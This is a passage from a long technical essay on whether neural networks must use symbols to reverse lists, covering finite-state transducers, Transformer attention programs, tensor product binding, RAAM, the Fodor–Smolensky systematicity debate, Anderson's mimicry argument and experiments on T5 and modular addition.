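A machine with a fixed number of states that reads a list once, from left to right, and can write while it reads needs only one state to copy lists of any length, because it can write each letter as it arrives. But no such machine can reverse lists of unlimited length. The reversed list starts with the last letter, and any letter might be the last, so the machine can't safely write anything until the list ends. Until then, its state has to hold the whole list. At some length there are more possible lists than states, so two different lists lead to the same state with nothing yet written, and the machine gives the same answer for both. Copying and reversal make equal demands only when the whole list has to pass through one state before the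 output begins.

A two-way machine, which can move back along the list, can reverse a list of any length with only five states. Filiot, Gauwin and colleagues (2013) give an example in *From Two-Way to One-Way Finite State Transducers*. It moves to the right end of the list without writing, then moves left, copying each letter it passes, and finally returns to the right end and stops. Given Q M Z, it writes Z, then M, then Q.

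While this machine is copying, its state is the same for Q M Z as for Q B Z. It never stores a letter, because the letters remain on the input tape until it copies them. The proof of injectivity does not apply to its state, because the machine also gets information about the list from the tape. One could restore the result by counting the tape as part of the system, much as Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues treat a Transformer's input as its external memory.

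Moving both ways lets a machine with finitely many states do more only on tasks with output. For yes-or-no questions, as Filiot and colleagues recall, researchers proved long ago that two-way machines can do nothing that one-way machines can't. A one-way machine can also match a two-way one if the input's length is limited, since it can then have a state for every possible list, but it may have to be enormous. *One-way definability of two-way word transducers* (2017) considers the task of writing a word twice, on a series of restricted sets of words. The size of the two-way machines grows only with the square of a parameter n, whereas the size of any one-way machine must be at least doubly exponential in n.

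A one-way machine can also reverse lists of any length if its memory can grow. With a stack, it adds Q, M and Z in turn, then takes off Z, M and Q. The streaming string transducers of Rajeev Alur and Pavol Černý instead keep strings in registers and can add a letter to the front of a string. Starting from an empty register, such a machine would hold Q, then M Q, then Z M Q, which is the reversed list. Both memories preserve all the distinctions that reversal requires, but after the machine reads the list, the stack holds the letters in their original order, while the register holds them in reverse.

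### Reversal by attention

Attention gives a Transformer another way back to the list. To fill place i of the output, it has to fetch the letter in place n + 1 − i of the input. Weiss and colleagues designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer, and the reversal program takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
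```

RASP numbers places from 0, so the indices of Q M Z are 0, 1 and 2. The expression `length - indices - 1` gives 2, 1 and 0, the places that the three output positions should read from. The `select` operation compares every index with each of these numbers and records the matches in a grid of true and false values, which pairs the first output position with Z, the second with M and the third with Q. The `aggregate` operation then moves the selected letters to their new positions. In a Transformer, an attention head performs both operations.

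The program also has to find the length of the list. It places a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, and each position then receives the average of these values. For Q M Z the average is 1/3, and dividing 1 by it gives the length, 3. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) works through a five-letter example, where every position receives 0.2, so the length is 5.

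The program takes two layers with one attention head each, because the network needs the list's length before it can choose positions. Weiss and colleagues trained Transformers of this size to reverse lists, and the best of four reached 99.99% accuracy. When they removed a layer, average accuracy fell to 23.1%, and doubling the number of heads in the remaining layer raised it only to 41.2%. This suggests that a Transformer of this kind needs two steps, though a one-layer solution may exist that training did not find. The program is also only one way to reverse a list, since the trained network they examined seemed to work out the length differently.

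The program depends on arithmetic with positions. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) studies idealized Transformers in which each attention head picks exactly one position. If their only information about position is which letters come before or after others, these Transformers can compute only functions that one-way machines can also compute, so they cannot reverse lists of arbitrary length. The paper's version of RASP with numbered positions can reverse a list, or each of several lists separated by markers. To fill position i between markers at positions p and q, it fetches the letter at position p + q − i. With markers at 0 and n + 1, this becomes n + 1 − i.

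Most large language models can't run the two-line program as it stands. They process text in one direction, so the position that holds the first letter has no access to the last. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a one-directional version of RASP for this reason, and notes that the restriction changes the programs considerably. A language model can still reverse a list by writing its answer after the list, where it has access to all the letters.

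In a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder, the proof of injectivity shows only that the vectors available to the decoder must together distinguish every list. Each vector may hold a single letter, and longer lists have more vectors. McCoy and colleagues restored the stronger requirement that one vector encode the entire list by building what they call a bottleneck Transformer, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first input position.

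### What a lookup table leaves open

Even with a bottleneck, a lookup table has every property that the task provably requires. If the encoder gives every list an arbitrary number and the decoder looks that number up, no two lists share a state, the state carries 28.3 bits, and the table maps onto the minimal machine. But this table doesn't satisfy claim 3, so claim 3 doesn't follow from the definition of reversal.

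A table of answers for all lists of up to six letters would take up a little over one gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. The usual objection, that the table would be too big, does hold for longer lists, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ lists of twenty letters, far too many for any table to hold.

For short lists, the better argument against a lookup table is that training covers too few lists to fill one. McCoy and colleagues trained each network on 50,000 lists, about 0.016% of the 321,272,406 possible ones. A system that had only a table of those examples would have to guess among 308,915,776 possible answers for an unfamiliar six-letter list. The ten reversal networks got all 5,000 of their unfamiliar test lists right, so they must have used some regularity that connects the lists they had seen with the lists they hadn't.

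That regularity need not involve symbols in the sense of claim 3. Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the input, so a system could treat each place as a separate problem. It could replace the giant table with six small ones of 26 rows each, counting places from the end of the list so that the last letter always comes out first. Their 156 rows are the familiar separate codes, one for each letter in each place. The 50,000 training examples cover almost none of the giant table, but they would cover the small ones many times over. If every training list had six letters, each combination of a letter and a place would appear about 1,900 times on average.

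A system with six small tables would reverse unfamiliar lists perfectly. Someone might reasonably call it symbolic because its answers would depend on identifiable parts, but it would not meet claim 3. Fifty thousand examples are plenty for learning either its 156 codes or the 32 shared codes that claim 3 describes.

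## Can a distributed vector hold and reverse a list without symbols?

A network that has codes for letters and codes for positions must still link each letter to its position. After the network reads Q M Z, for example, its vector must record that Z is third. If the only way to do this were to store each letter in its own compartment, reversing the list would require something close to the memory cells of claim 5.

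### The binding problem

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so the vector for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, which doesn't show who chases whom. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" doesn't help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum whichever animal is the subject.

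The binding problem, as cognitive scientists call it, is how a network can record which item goes with which position. If the network only adds the item vectors together, Q M Z and Z M Q have the same sum, so no decoder could reverse both.

Early networks usually encoded the order of a list by giving each position its own pool of units. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of input units for each position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, points out that such pools are registers, like those in a conventional computer. He wanted an encoding that spreads each position over many units, just as a distributed representation spreads each letter.

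### Tensor products

The tensor product of two vectors is a grid containing every product of a number from the first vector and a number from the second. A vector of n numbers and a vector of m numbers give a grid of nm numbers, and each can be the activation of one unit. To encode a list, one takes the tensor product of each filler and its role, then adds up the grids:

```
T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ
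```

Here fᵢ is the vector for the letter in place i, rᵢ is the vector for that place, and ⊗ is the tensor product. Multiplying each letter's vector by its place's vector before adding the products preserves which letter goes with which place.

Take an alphabet of two letters, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and two places, with first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). The list AB is then:

```
A ⊗ first     B ⊗ second       AB
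  1   1         0   0         1   1
  0   0    +    1  −1    =    1  −1
```

To reverse the list, multiply this grid on the right by a matrix that keeps the first column and changes the sign of the second:

```
   AB                          BA
  1   1         1   0         1  −1
  1  −1    ×    0  −1    =    1   1
```

The result is the code for BA, which is the sum of B ⊗ first and A ⊗ second. The sign change turns (1, 1) into (1, −1) and (1, −1) into (1, 1), which swaps the two places. The multiplication acts on both terms of the sum at once, so A moves to second place as B moves to first. No step extracts a letter or determines which letters are in the list. The same matrix would reverse a list containing another letter, C, whatever vector represented C.

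One can still read each letter by multiplying the grid by an unbinding vector for its place, an operation Smolensky calls unbinding. The unbinding vectors here are (½, ½) for first place and (½, −½) for second. To find the first letter in the grid for BA, the top row gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 and the bottom row gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The result is (0, 1), which is B. The unbinding vector for second place gives (1, 0), which is A.

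In this example, the top row of units is for A and the bottom row is for B, so the places are distributed but the letters aren't. We can distribute the letters too, by setting A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1):

```
   AB              BA
  2   0           2   0
  0   2           0  −2
```

The same sign change turns one grid into the other. Each letter in each place now contributes to all four units, and in two of them the contributions cancel to zero.

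### How many letters fit?

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the vectors for the occupied places are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The letter vectors need not be independent, so five binary digits per letter are enough to tell 26 letters apart. Six independent place vectors require at least six numbers each, so 6 × 5 = 30 units can hold any list of up to six letters.

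A cruder method unbinds with the place vector itself. If the place vectors are at right angles, this gives the right letter, up to a scaling factor. Otherwise, the result also includes some of the other letters. For example, if first = (1, 0) and second = (0.8, 0.6), reading the first place of AB gives A plus 0.8 times B. The exact unbinding vector, (1, −4/3), gives A alone.

If the place vectors are random and have length one, the average leak between two places is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of units that encode a place. Smolensky calculated that a list can have about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 letters before the total expected leak is as large as the correct letter. That is about 13 letters for N = 100 and 126 for N = 10,000. He considered the estimate very conservative, because many of the errors have opposite signs and cancel.

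Once every register in a set holds a letter, the network can't store any more. A tensor product network can keep adding letters, though all of them become harder to read. This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a network's memory can't grow without changes to its connections. The memory is still limited, however, because the number of distinguishable states is fixed.

Storing two lists in one vector can also lose the information about which items were in the same list. Adding the code for AB to the code for CD gives the same grid as adding the code for AD to the code for CB, however many units there are, because both sums contain A and C in first place and B and D in second. Roles based on neighbours can avoid this. For example, one network that learned English past tenses identified each sound by the sounds immediately before and after it. But under that scheme AAA and AAAA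 contain the same set of fillers and roles, so a network that relied on the set alone could not reverse both.

### Lists of different lengths

The sign change reverses only two-letter lists. When a list is reversed, an A in first place should stay there if the list has one letter, move to second place if it has two, and move to third if it has three.

If places count from the left, no single matrix can reverse lists of every length, even one that acts on the whole grid at once. Reversing a one-letter list leaves it unchanged, so the matrix must leave A ⊗ first and B ⊗ first unchanged. Reversing BB also leaves it unchanged, so the matrix must leave B ⊗ second unchanged too. But then it turns AB into AB, not BA. The network could apply a different matrix for each length, but its state would have to contain the length, and something would have to select the matrix.

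Counting places from the end avoids the difficulty. Each time a letter arrives, the encoder moves every earlier letter one place further from the end and adds the new letter in last place:

```
new T = (old T) × S + f ⊗ last
```

The matrix S turns "last" into "second from last", "second from last" into "third from last", and so on. After Q M Z, the grid contains Z as last, M as second from last and Q as third from last. A decoder that unbinds the places in that order produces Z M Q and can stop when it gets a vector of zeros. The calculation never uses the list's length. Forming a tensor product generally requires units that multiply two activations together, but here ordinary fixed weights can do all the encoding because S is the same at every step and new letters always enter in the same place.

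This procedure is functionally a stack. An implementationalist could fairly say that anyone who understands the network will describe it as adding letters to a stack and removing them. But no particular unit or group of units has to hold Q.

### Are the registers merely hidden?

The network may still contain registers in another form. In the first grid for AB, the average of the two columns is (1, 0) and half their difference is (0, 1). If we describe the network by these two quantities instead of by its units, A and B are held separately, as they would be in registers, and reversal swaps them.

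Smolensky concedes that a network with registers and a network with distributed places will behave in the same way, subject to a few qualifications, if every unit's activation is just a weighted sum of its inputs. But local damage and training affect the two networks differently, and the equivalence fails if the network has nonlinear units, as nearly all practical networks do.

The freedom to redescribe a network causes trouble for claim 3 too. McCoy and colleagues use a version of the formula in which a further matrix W reshapes the grid and a constant b shifts it:

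```
E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b
```

The formula includes W because a network's units need not form a grid. But if each of the 26 letters and each of the six places has its own unit, the grid has one entry for every letter in every place, 156 in all, and W can turn each entry into any vector. The formula therefore also fits a network with 156 unrelated codes. A good fit supports claim 3 only if the letter and place vectors are too short to allow this, or if the formula correctly predicts combinations that the researchers left out when fitting it.

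### Compressed codes

Grids grow quickly, especially when the items in a list are themselves lists. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations avoid this by adding up the entries along the grid's diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, so that the result is no longer than the original vectors. A two-by-two grid has two such sums, the top left entry plus the bottom right one, and the top right entry plus the bottom left one. With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), AB becomes (0, 2) and BA becomes (2, 0). But AA also becomes (2, 0), so a decoder can't distinguish it from BA. Such collisions are unlikely with long random vectors, but the decoded letters still contain some noise, so the system has to compare each one with the letters it knows.

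Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), from 1990, learns its own compression. In the version for lists, each letter and each list has a code of k numbers. The network has 2k input units, k hidden units and 2k output units, and is trained to reproduce its input at its output. Since all information from the input has to pass through the k hidden units, their activations become a compressed code for the pair of codes in the input.

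To encode the list Q M Z, the first half of the network compresses the code for an empty list together with Q, then compresses the result with M, and then compresses that result with Z. The second half undoes these steps. It recovers Z and the code for Q M from the final code, then recovers M and the code for Q from the code for Q M. The letters come out in the order Z M Q, so the network reverses the list just by unpacking it.

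In *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991) use RAAM as their main example of a system without traditional symbols. A Lisp list gets longer as a program adds items, whereas a RAAM code has a fixed length, with all its items superimposed on the same units. They add that a symbol in such a system may take a slightly different form in each context. If the code for Q depends heavily on its neighbours, claim 3 holds only roughly or not at all.

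The lecture notes *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describe a second network that learned to produce all the words of an encoded sentence at once, instead of unpacking the code one item at a time. After training on the codes for 50 sentences, it got every word right in 81% of another 50. Most of its mistakes preserved the grammar, replacing a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb.

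### Transforming a sentence as a whole

In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers tested whether a network could transform such codes without unpacking them. He used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John love Michael", and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is love by John". A RAAM learned to compress each sentence to 13 numbers. A second network learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. When he unpacked its answers, all 50 were correct.

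This is close to list reversal, because the two names have to change places. But the RAAM had already learned to compress all the sentences, including the 50 in the test, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on only a sample of the sentences, it generalized less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes he chose for the words, and reports that 100% generalization is possible on his original sentences.

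The experiment is also harder to interpret than the two-by-two grid. Chalmers's procedure has no step that unpacks a sentence before transforming it, but the second network's hidden units might recover the names during the transformation. We could find out only by analyzing those units.

Later networks applied the same idea to logic. Steedman, in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, describes an experiment by Lars Niklasson and Timothy van Gelder in which a network learned to rewrite formulas of the form "P implies Q" as "not P, or Q". The network succeeded even when symbols appeared in positions they had not occupied in training, although one critic doubted that the result was statistically reliable. In 2001 Jane Neumann replicated the result and, using holographic reduced representations, extended it to formulas embedded in new ways. Her networks also learned to infer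 Q from "P, and P implies Q". Steedman cautions that a practical reasoning system would also have to pick suitable pairs of formulas from a larger collection and search for a proof. He thinks it is unclear whether neural computation is a helpful way to think about those steps, which may be where thought becomes distinctly symbolic.

An ordinary program can reverse a list without touching its items by setting a flag that makes every later step read from the other end. So a system that leaves the items alone when it reverses a list could still use conventional symbols. List reversal therefore doesn't support as sharp a contrast between the two kinds of system as Blank and colleagues draw. They regard operations on whole structures as probably the most important functional difference, since a Lisp program must remove the first three items of a list to test the fourth.

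### Two kinds of compositionality

In 1990, the philosopher van Gelder offered a better way to make the distinction. A representation has concatenative compositionality if it physically contains its parts, as the written list Q M Z contains a Q. It has functional compositionality if general, reliable procedures can build it from its parts and recover the parts from it. Concatenation is one way to achieve this, but there are others.

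For example, Gödel numbering, from mathematical logic, can turn a list into a single number. If A is 1 and B is 2, and these numbers are used as powers of successive primes, AB becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18 and BA becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. Factorizing 18 recovers the list, even though neither digit of 18 stands for A. Tensor products and RAAM codes are functionally compositional in the same way, at least as long as the network can unpack them accurately.

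Functional compositionality is weaker than claim 3, however. A codebook for a limited set of lists also reliably converts letters to code and back. Van Gelder requires the procedures to be general, which counts against the codebook, but this requirement doesn't determine how much the codes for two lists must have in common. Tensor product codes are related in a definite way, since replacing A with B always adds the difference between the two letter vectors, multiplied by the vector for the place, whatever the other letters are.

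### Can absent parts cause anything?

Smolensky had already argued in 1988 that symbols belong to an approximate, higher-level description of a network. The activations of individual units, which he called subsymbols, do the computing. A single step in a symbolic program, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations. The network satisfies many soft constraints at once, so hard rules can describe its competence, but its performance will typically deviate from them.

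In the 1990 paper, Smolensky compared this with particle physics, where discrete species of particles exist within continuous spaces of states. He opposed using networks merely to run symbolic programs, which he thought would remain just as brittle. He believed that the information a network processes often has useful symbolic descriptions, and that researchers should take these descriptions seriously.

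In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, reprinted from 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin rejected tensor products as an answer to the systematicity argument. They stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the other is. The letters in a tensor product don't meet this standard. For example, with distributed letters, the code for A in first place is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the code for B in second place is 1, −1, −1, 1. The four units that hold AB have activations of 2, 0, 0 and 2, so only the sum of the two codes occurs in the network. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't present can't cause anything, and so can't explain why the network treats related structures alike.

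They also argued that a theory has to explain why, as a matter of natural law, minds of this kind must be systematic, and that showing a network can be systematic isn't enough. The cognitive scientist Hadley, who disputes this argument, observes that if it were correct, it would be doubtful whether any existing network could do better than Smolensky's.

Smolensky's answer relies on two levels of description. In a 1992 paper, he stated that the same mental representations are patterns of activity at the lower level and symbolic structures at the higher one. Activations and weights cause the network's behavior, and the symbolic constituents help explain it. Guarini defends this division in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* and argues that networks can account for systematic representations without implementing a Classical architecture.

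In the worked example, subtracting 2 from both units in the bottom row of the distributed code for AB replaces "A in first place" with "B in first place" and leaves the second letter alone, so the list becomes BB. The reversing matrix then gives BB instead of BA. "A in first place" is therefore a cause of the A at the end of the answer if a cause is something one can change to change the outcome, but not if a cause must be a separate physical item. Fodor and McLaughlin's argument about causes depends on the stricter notion, but the explanation of how the network reverses the list works without it.

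By their definition, a tensor product network isn't Classical. This helps Smolensky, because one half of the dilemma posed by critics of networks was that a network might merely implement a Classical system, and a network without Classical constituents can't do that. They have a better case on necessity. The formula allows a network to bind every letter to every place in the same way but doesn't force it to, so something else, such as training, has to explain why a particular network does. Symbol systems need a similar explanation, though, since they don't have to allow every combination either.

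The exchange did not bring agreement. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major defender of the Classical view who had conceded the point in print. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. In *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, McLaughlin (1997) was still replying to Smolensky, who had by then written more on the subject.

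### Which of the five claims are still necessary?

The task does not require claim 5 to be true. The encoder that counts from the end spreads all the letters over the same units, so no cell holds a discrete symbol for a separate process to fetch. The decoder's unbinding comes closest to reading from an address, but it takes a weighted sum over the whole grid. The registers that appear when we redescribe the vector are patterns across the units, so a defender of claim 5 who accepts them as memory cells gives up the literal separation that the claim asserts.

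Distributed encodings don't count against claims 1 and 2 or, by themselves, against claims 3 and 4. A tensor product is the clearest example of binding items to positions in one uniform way, and in the worked example the answer depends on those parts. A reversal network can therefore use symbols in this sense and still have fully distributed representations. The lookup table and the 156 separate codes remain the counterexamples to the idea that claim 3 must hold. A RAAM might be another, if its code for Q varied so much from list to list that the network had no single code for Q.

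## Can performance on new inputs rule out non-symbolic solutions?

A network with 156 separate codes passes an ordinary test on unfamiliar lists as easily as a network that reuses its codes for letters and places. Researchers can make the test harder by putting Q in a place it never occupied during training, bringing in letters the network has never had to reverse, or using longer lists. Passing each of these tests counts against some rival to the symbolic account. But in 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can never settle which representation a system uses.

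### Anderson's mimicry result

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) discussed a debate about what people store when they picture something. One camp thought they store something like pictures, and the other thought they store propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson thought neither camp's experiments could settle the debate, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and a theorist can offset a change in one by changing the other.

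His proof splits a theory into a set of internal states and three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into a state, transformation (T) turns one state into another, and decoding (D) turns a state into a response. Now take a rival theory with quite different states, and let a function f pair each original state with a state of the rival. Two original states must never share a partner, and there must be a way to compute the inverse, f⁻¹. The rival then needs these processes:

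```
E* = f E         encode as before, then translate
T* = f T f⁻¹     translate back, transform, translate again
D* = D f⁻¹       translate back, then respond
```

When E\*, T\* and D\* run in sequence, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so D\*T\*E\* equals DTE. The rival therefore gives the same response as DTE to every stimulus, including untested ones. It also goes through a matching series of steps, so it can reproduce the response times if we assume its steps are fast enough.

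Anderson's example was an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter, such as R, and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's rival theory, the mind stores a list of statements about the letter's line segments, their lengths and their angles, and turns the letter by changing an angle in the list a little at a time. In both theories, a more tilted letter takes more steps.

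The same construction works for list reversal. Suppose a network encodes lists as tensor products, and let f assign an arbitrary number to each of the network's possible states. The resulting codebook reverses every list the network reverses and makes the same mistakes on the rest, so no list, however unusual, would distinguish the two.

Anderson's condition on f is that the rival must distinguish whatever the original distinguishes, which closely resembles claim 2. By Anderson's argument, correct reversal can't also show that the states have the structure described in claim 3.

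However, the codebook's numbers follow no pattern, so it seems to have only two ways of working out an answer. It could translate the number back into a tensor product, reverse that, and translate again, but then it would contain the structure it was supposed to do without. Or it could store every answer, which is impractical for long lists. Anderson wrote that if the simplest mimic of a theory had to translate back and forth in this way, parsimony would be a reason to reject it. But he found simpler mimics in practice, as with the tilted letters. The 156 separate codes are such a mimic for list reversal, since they reverse lists without any translation.

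### The same answers or the same steps?

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restated a criticism of Anderson that he had first published in 1979. Two theories are weakly equivalent if their mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Pylyshyn thought cognitive science aims at strong equivalence, which also requires the same internal states and the same rules for moving between them. Suppose two theories predict the same response times for a person. In one, the times are calculated from an equation, and in the other, they correspond to the number of operations the mind performs. He argued that psychologists would prefer the second theory.

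He also separated a claim's meaning from how anyone might test it. If "this system uses a picture" has definite truth conditions, it is a sound scientific hypothesis even before someone invents the right experiment. That seems correct, but it is an objection to a stronger thesis than Anderson's proof supports. Anderson could accept that there is a fact about the representation and still deny that we can learn it from behaviour.

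Pylyshyn's point about response times works best against a theorist who adjusts the speed of each step only to fit the data. It helps little with neural networks, because a recurrent network takes one step per letter whatever its states contain. The network therefore needs the same time to reverse Q M Z whether it uses shared or separate codes.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's conclusions did not follow from his theorem. The fallacies he listed include the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. He also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because it can accommodate data that supported an image theory. He thought a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively.

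The objection about the one-to-one function has some merit for networks. When there is noise, a network that superimposes the letters of a list may confuse two similar lists, while a network that stores the letters in separate registers keeps the lists apart. No one-to-one function then connects the two networks' final states, and the networks make different errors. Anderson's theorem doesn't apply to such pairs of networks, so the disagreement is partly about how often such a function connects real competing models.

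Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is also sceptical, arguing that researchers can't use the available evidence to select one computational model of the mind unless they can correlate the model's states with brain states. Anderson had made an exception for decisive physiological data, but doubted that neuroscientists would find any. Researchers who study artificial networks are better placed, because they can read and change every activation.

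Anderson's result also limits behavioural tests less than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that most models make different predictions, and that refuting one model refutes every model that makes the same predictions. His mimic also copies a finished system whose response to every input is already fixed, whereas a network has to learn its responses from a sample. Two networks can give the same responses to the whole sample but respond differently to new lists because of how they encoded the old ones. Tests on new inputs are therefore informative only when combined with assumptions about learning.

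### Two ways to add on a clock

Anderson's mimics are theoretical constructions, but trained networks also sometimes reach the same answers by different methods. In the best-known example, *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. People do the same calculation with 12 when they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

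Both kinds of network that they described place the numbers around circles. On a 12-hour dial each hour takes up 30°, so 9 stands at 270° and 5 at 150°. The algorithm they called the Clock adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, and 60° is the position of 2. The network holds each point as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply the two inputs together:

```
cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
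sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b
```

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. For 11 and 1, half the total angle is 180°, but the midpoint lies at 0°. The answer is still correct, because doubling either angle gives the same direction.

The Pizza method is less reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is exactly at the centre, so it has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others.

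The network's design influenced which algorithm it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally tended to learn the Pizza. Both algorithms give the same answers, but a Pizza network favours the correct answer by a smaller margin when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Researchers can therefore sometimes distinguish mechanisms by how strongly a network prefers an answer, even if its answers are always right.

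Later work has made the example less clear-cut. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract procedure, in which each circle roughly indicates the answer and the circles together determine it. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), by some of the same people, argues that even the representations are geometrically equivalent. If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza differ at a detailed level of description but not at a more abstract one. The number of algorithms for a task therefore depends on the level of description used to count them.

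Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) provide a sharper contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each of their networks draws a single picture by taking a point's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation.

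Here, even testing every point in the picture would not show which network has usable parts. But these networks had only one picture to learn, and that task did not reward reusing parts. A network that has to reverse thousands of different lists is under more pressure to treat Q the same way wherever it appears.

### New letters and flipped vocabularies

In 2022 Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested how much a network's success depends on the kind of novelty in its inputs. They took T5, an encoder-decoder Transformer from 2020 that was already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on sequences of lower-case letters. In one task, the word "copy" or "reverse" came before the sequence and T5 had to write the result. The other three tasks required a yes-or-no decision about whether a second sequence was a copy or a reversal of the first, whether a sequence was a palindrome, or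 whether any letter occurred more than once.

The letters came from two sets of ten. In the new-letter test, T5 trained on one set and was tested on the other. The flipped test was more demanding. During training, T5 copied sequences from one set and reversed sequences from the other, and the test swapped the sets. The decision tasks paired each of the two answers with a different set and swapped them in the same way. In these tasks, T5 could therefore get every training example right by recognizing the letters and ignoring their arrangement. In some versions, 1% or 10% of the examples broke this pattern.

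| Task | New letters | Flipped | Flipped, 1% exceptions | Flipped, 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy / reverse | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Detect copy / reversal | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Detect palindrome / none | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Detect repetition / none | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.10 |

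*Share of test items that T5 got right, for each of the two kinds of item in a task.*

T5 scored near zero because it consistently answered according to which letters it saw. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would have scored about 0.5. The scores for repetition are the most striking. They were 0.96 and 1.00 on new letters, as they would be if T5 had learned a general rule, but at most 0.30 with flipped sets, even after 10% of the training examples had contradicted the shortcut.

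This is good evidence that a high score on new letters doesn't show which regularity a network will learn when there is an easier one, but not that T5 is unable to represent the rule for repetition. When 10% of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut still gives the right answer for the other 90%, so training penalizes it only modestly.

T5 had also encountered all the new letters in its original training, and Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that this may already have taught it to reproduce any item it received. Geiger and colleagues apply a stricter standard in their experiments on sameness, where the test items have nothing in common with the training items. They argue that any overlap lets a network exploit quirks of the training data without learning the relation itself.

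T5's performance held up much better after the flip on copying and reversing than on the decisions. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues explain this by proposing that a Transformer can use its input and output as external memory. To reverse a list, T5 attends to the last position, writes the letter it finds there, and moves back one position. Writing a letter stores it in the output, which T5 can read again at the next step. A yes-or-no answer takes a single step of output, so all the comparisons have to happen inside the network.

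The proposal fits the gap in the scores, but another difference between the tasks might explain it equally well. In the copying and reversing task, the word in front specified what T5 should do, even when the letters suggested the opposite. The decision tasks had no such instruction, and the letters alone determined every training answer. A fairer comparison would let T5 write down its letter-by-letter checks before answering yes or no. If external memory explains the gap, T5's scores on flipped sets should then improve.

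A network that must answer in one step can still learn a general rule. With only 1% of exceptions, T5 detected copies and reversals with accuracies of 1.00 and 0.94. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues think repetition is harder because the matching letters can be anywhere, whereas in a copy or a palindrome they are in corresponding places. They had no explanation for why palindromes needed more exceptions than copies.

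T5's scores don't show how present-day systems perform. Current language models reverse short lists on request, without special training, and many can write and run a program to do it. When they do, the symbolic program reverses the list, which is a clearer example of external symbolic machinery than anything in the T5 experiment. But success with one wording is still limited evidence of a general rule. Griffiths and colleagues note that small changes to the input, such as misspellings, can alter language models' behaviour in unexpected ways.

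### Letters in places they have never occupied
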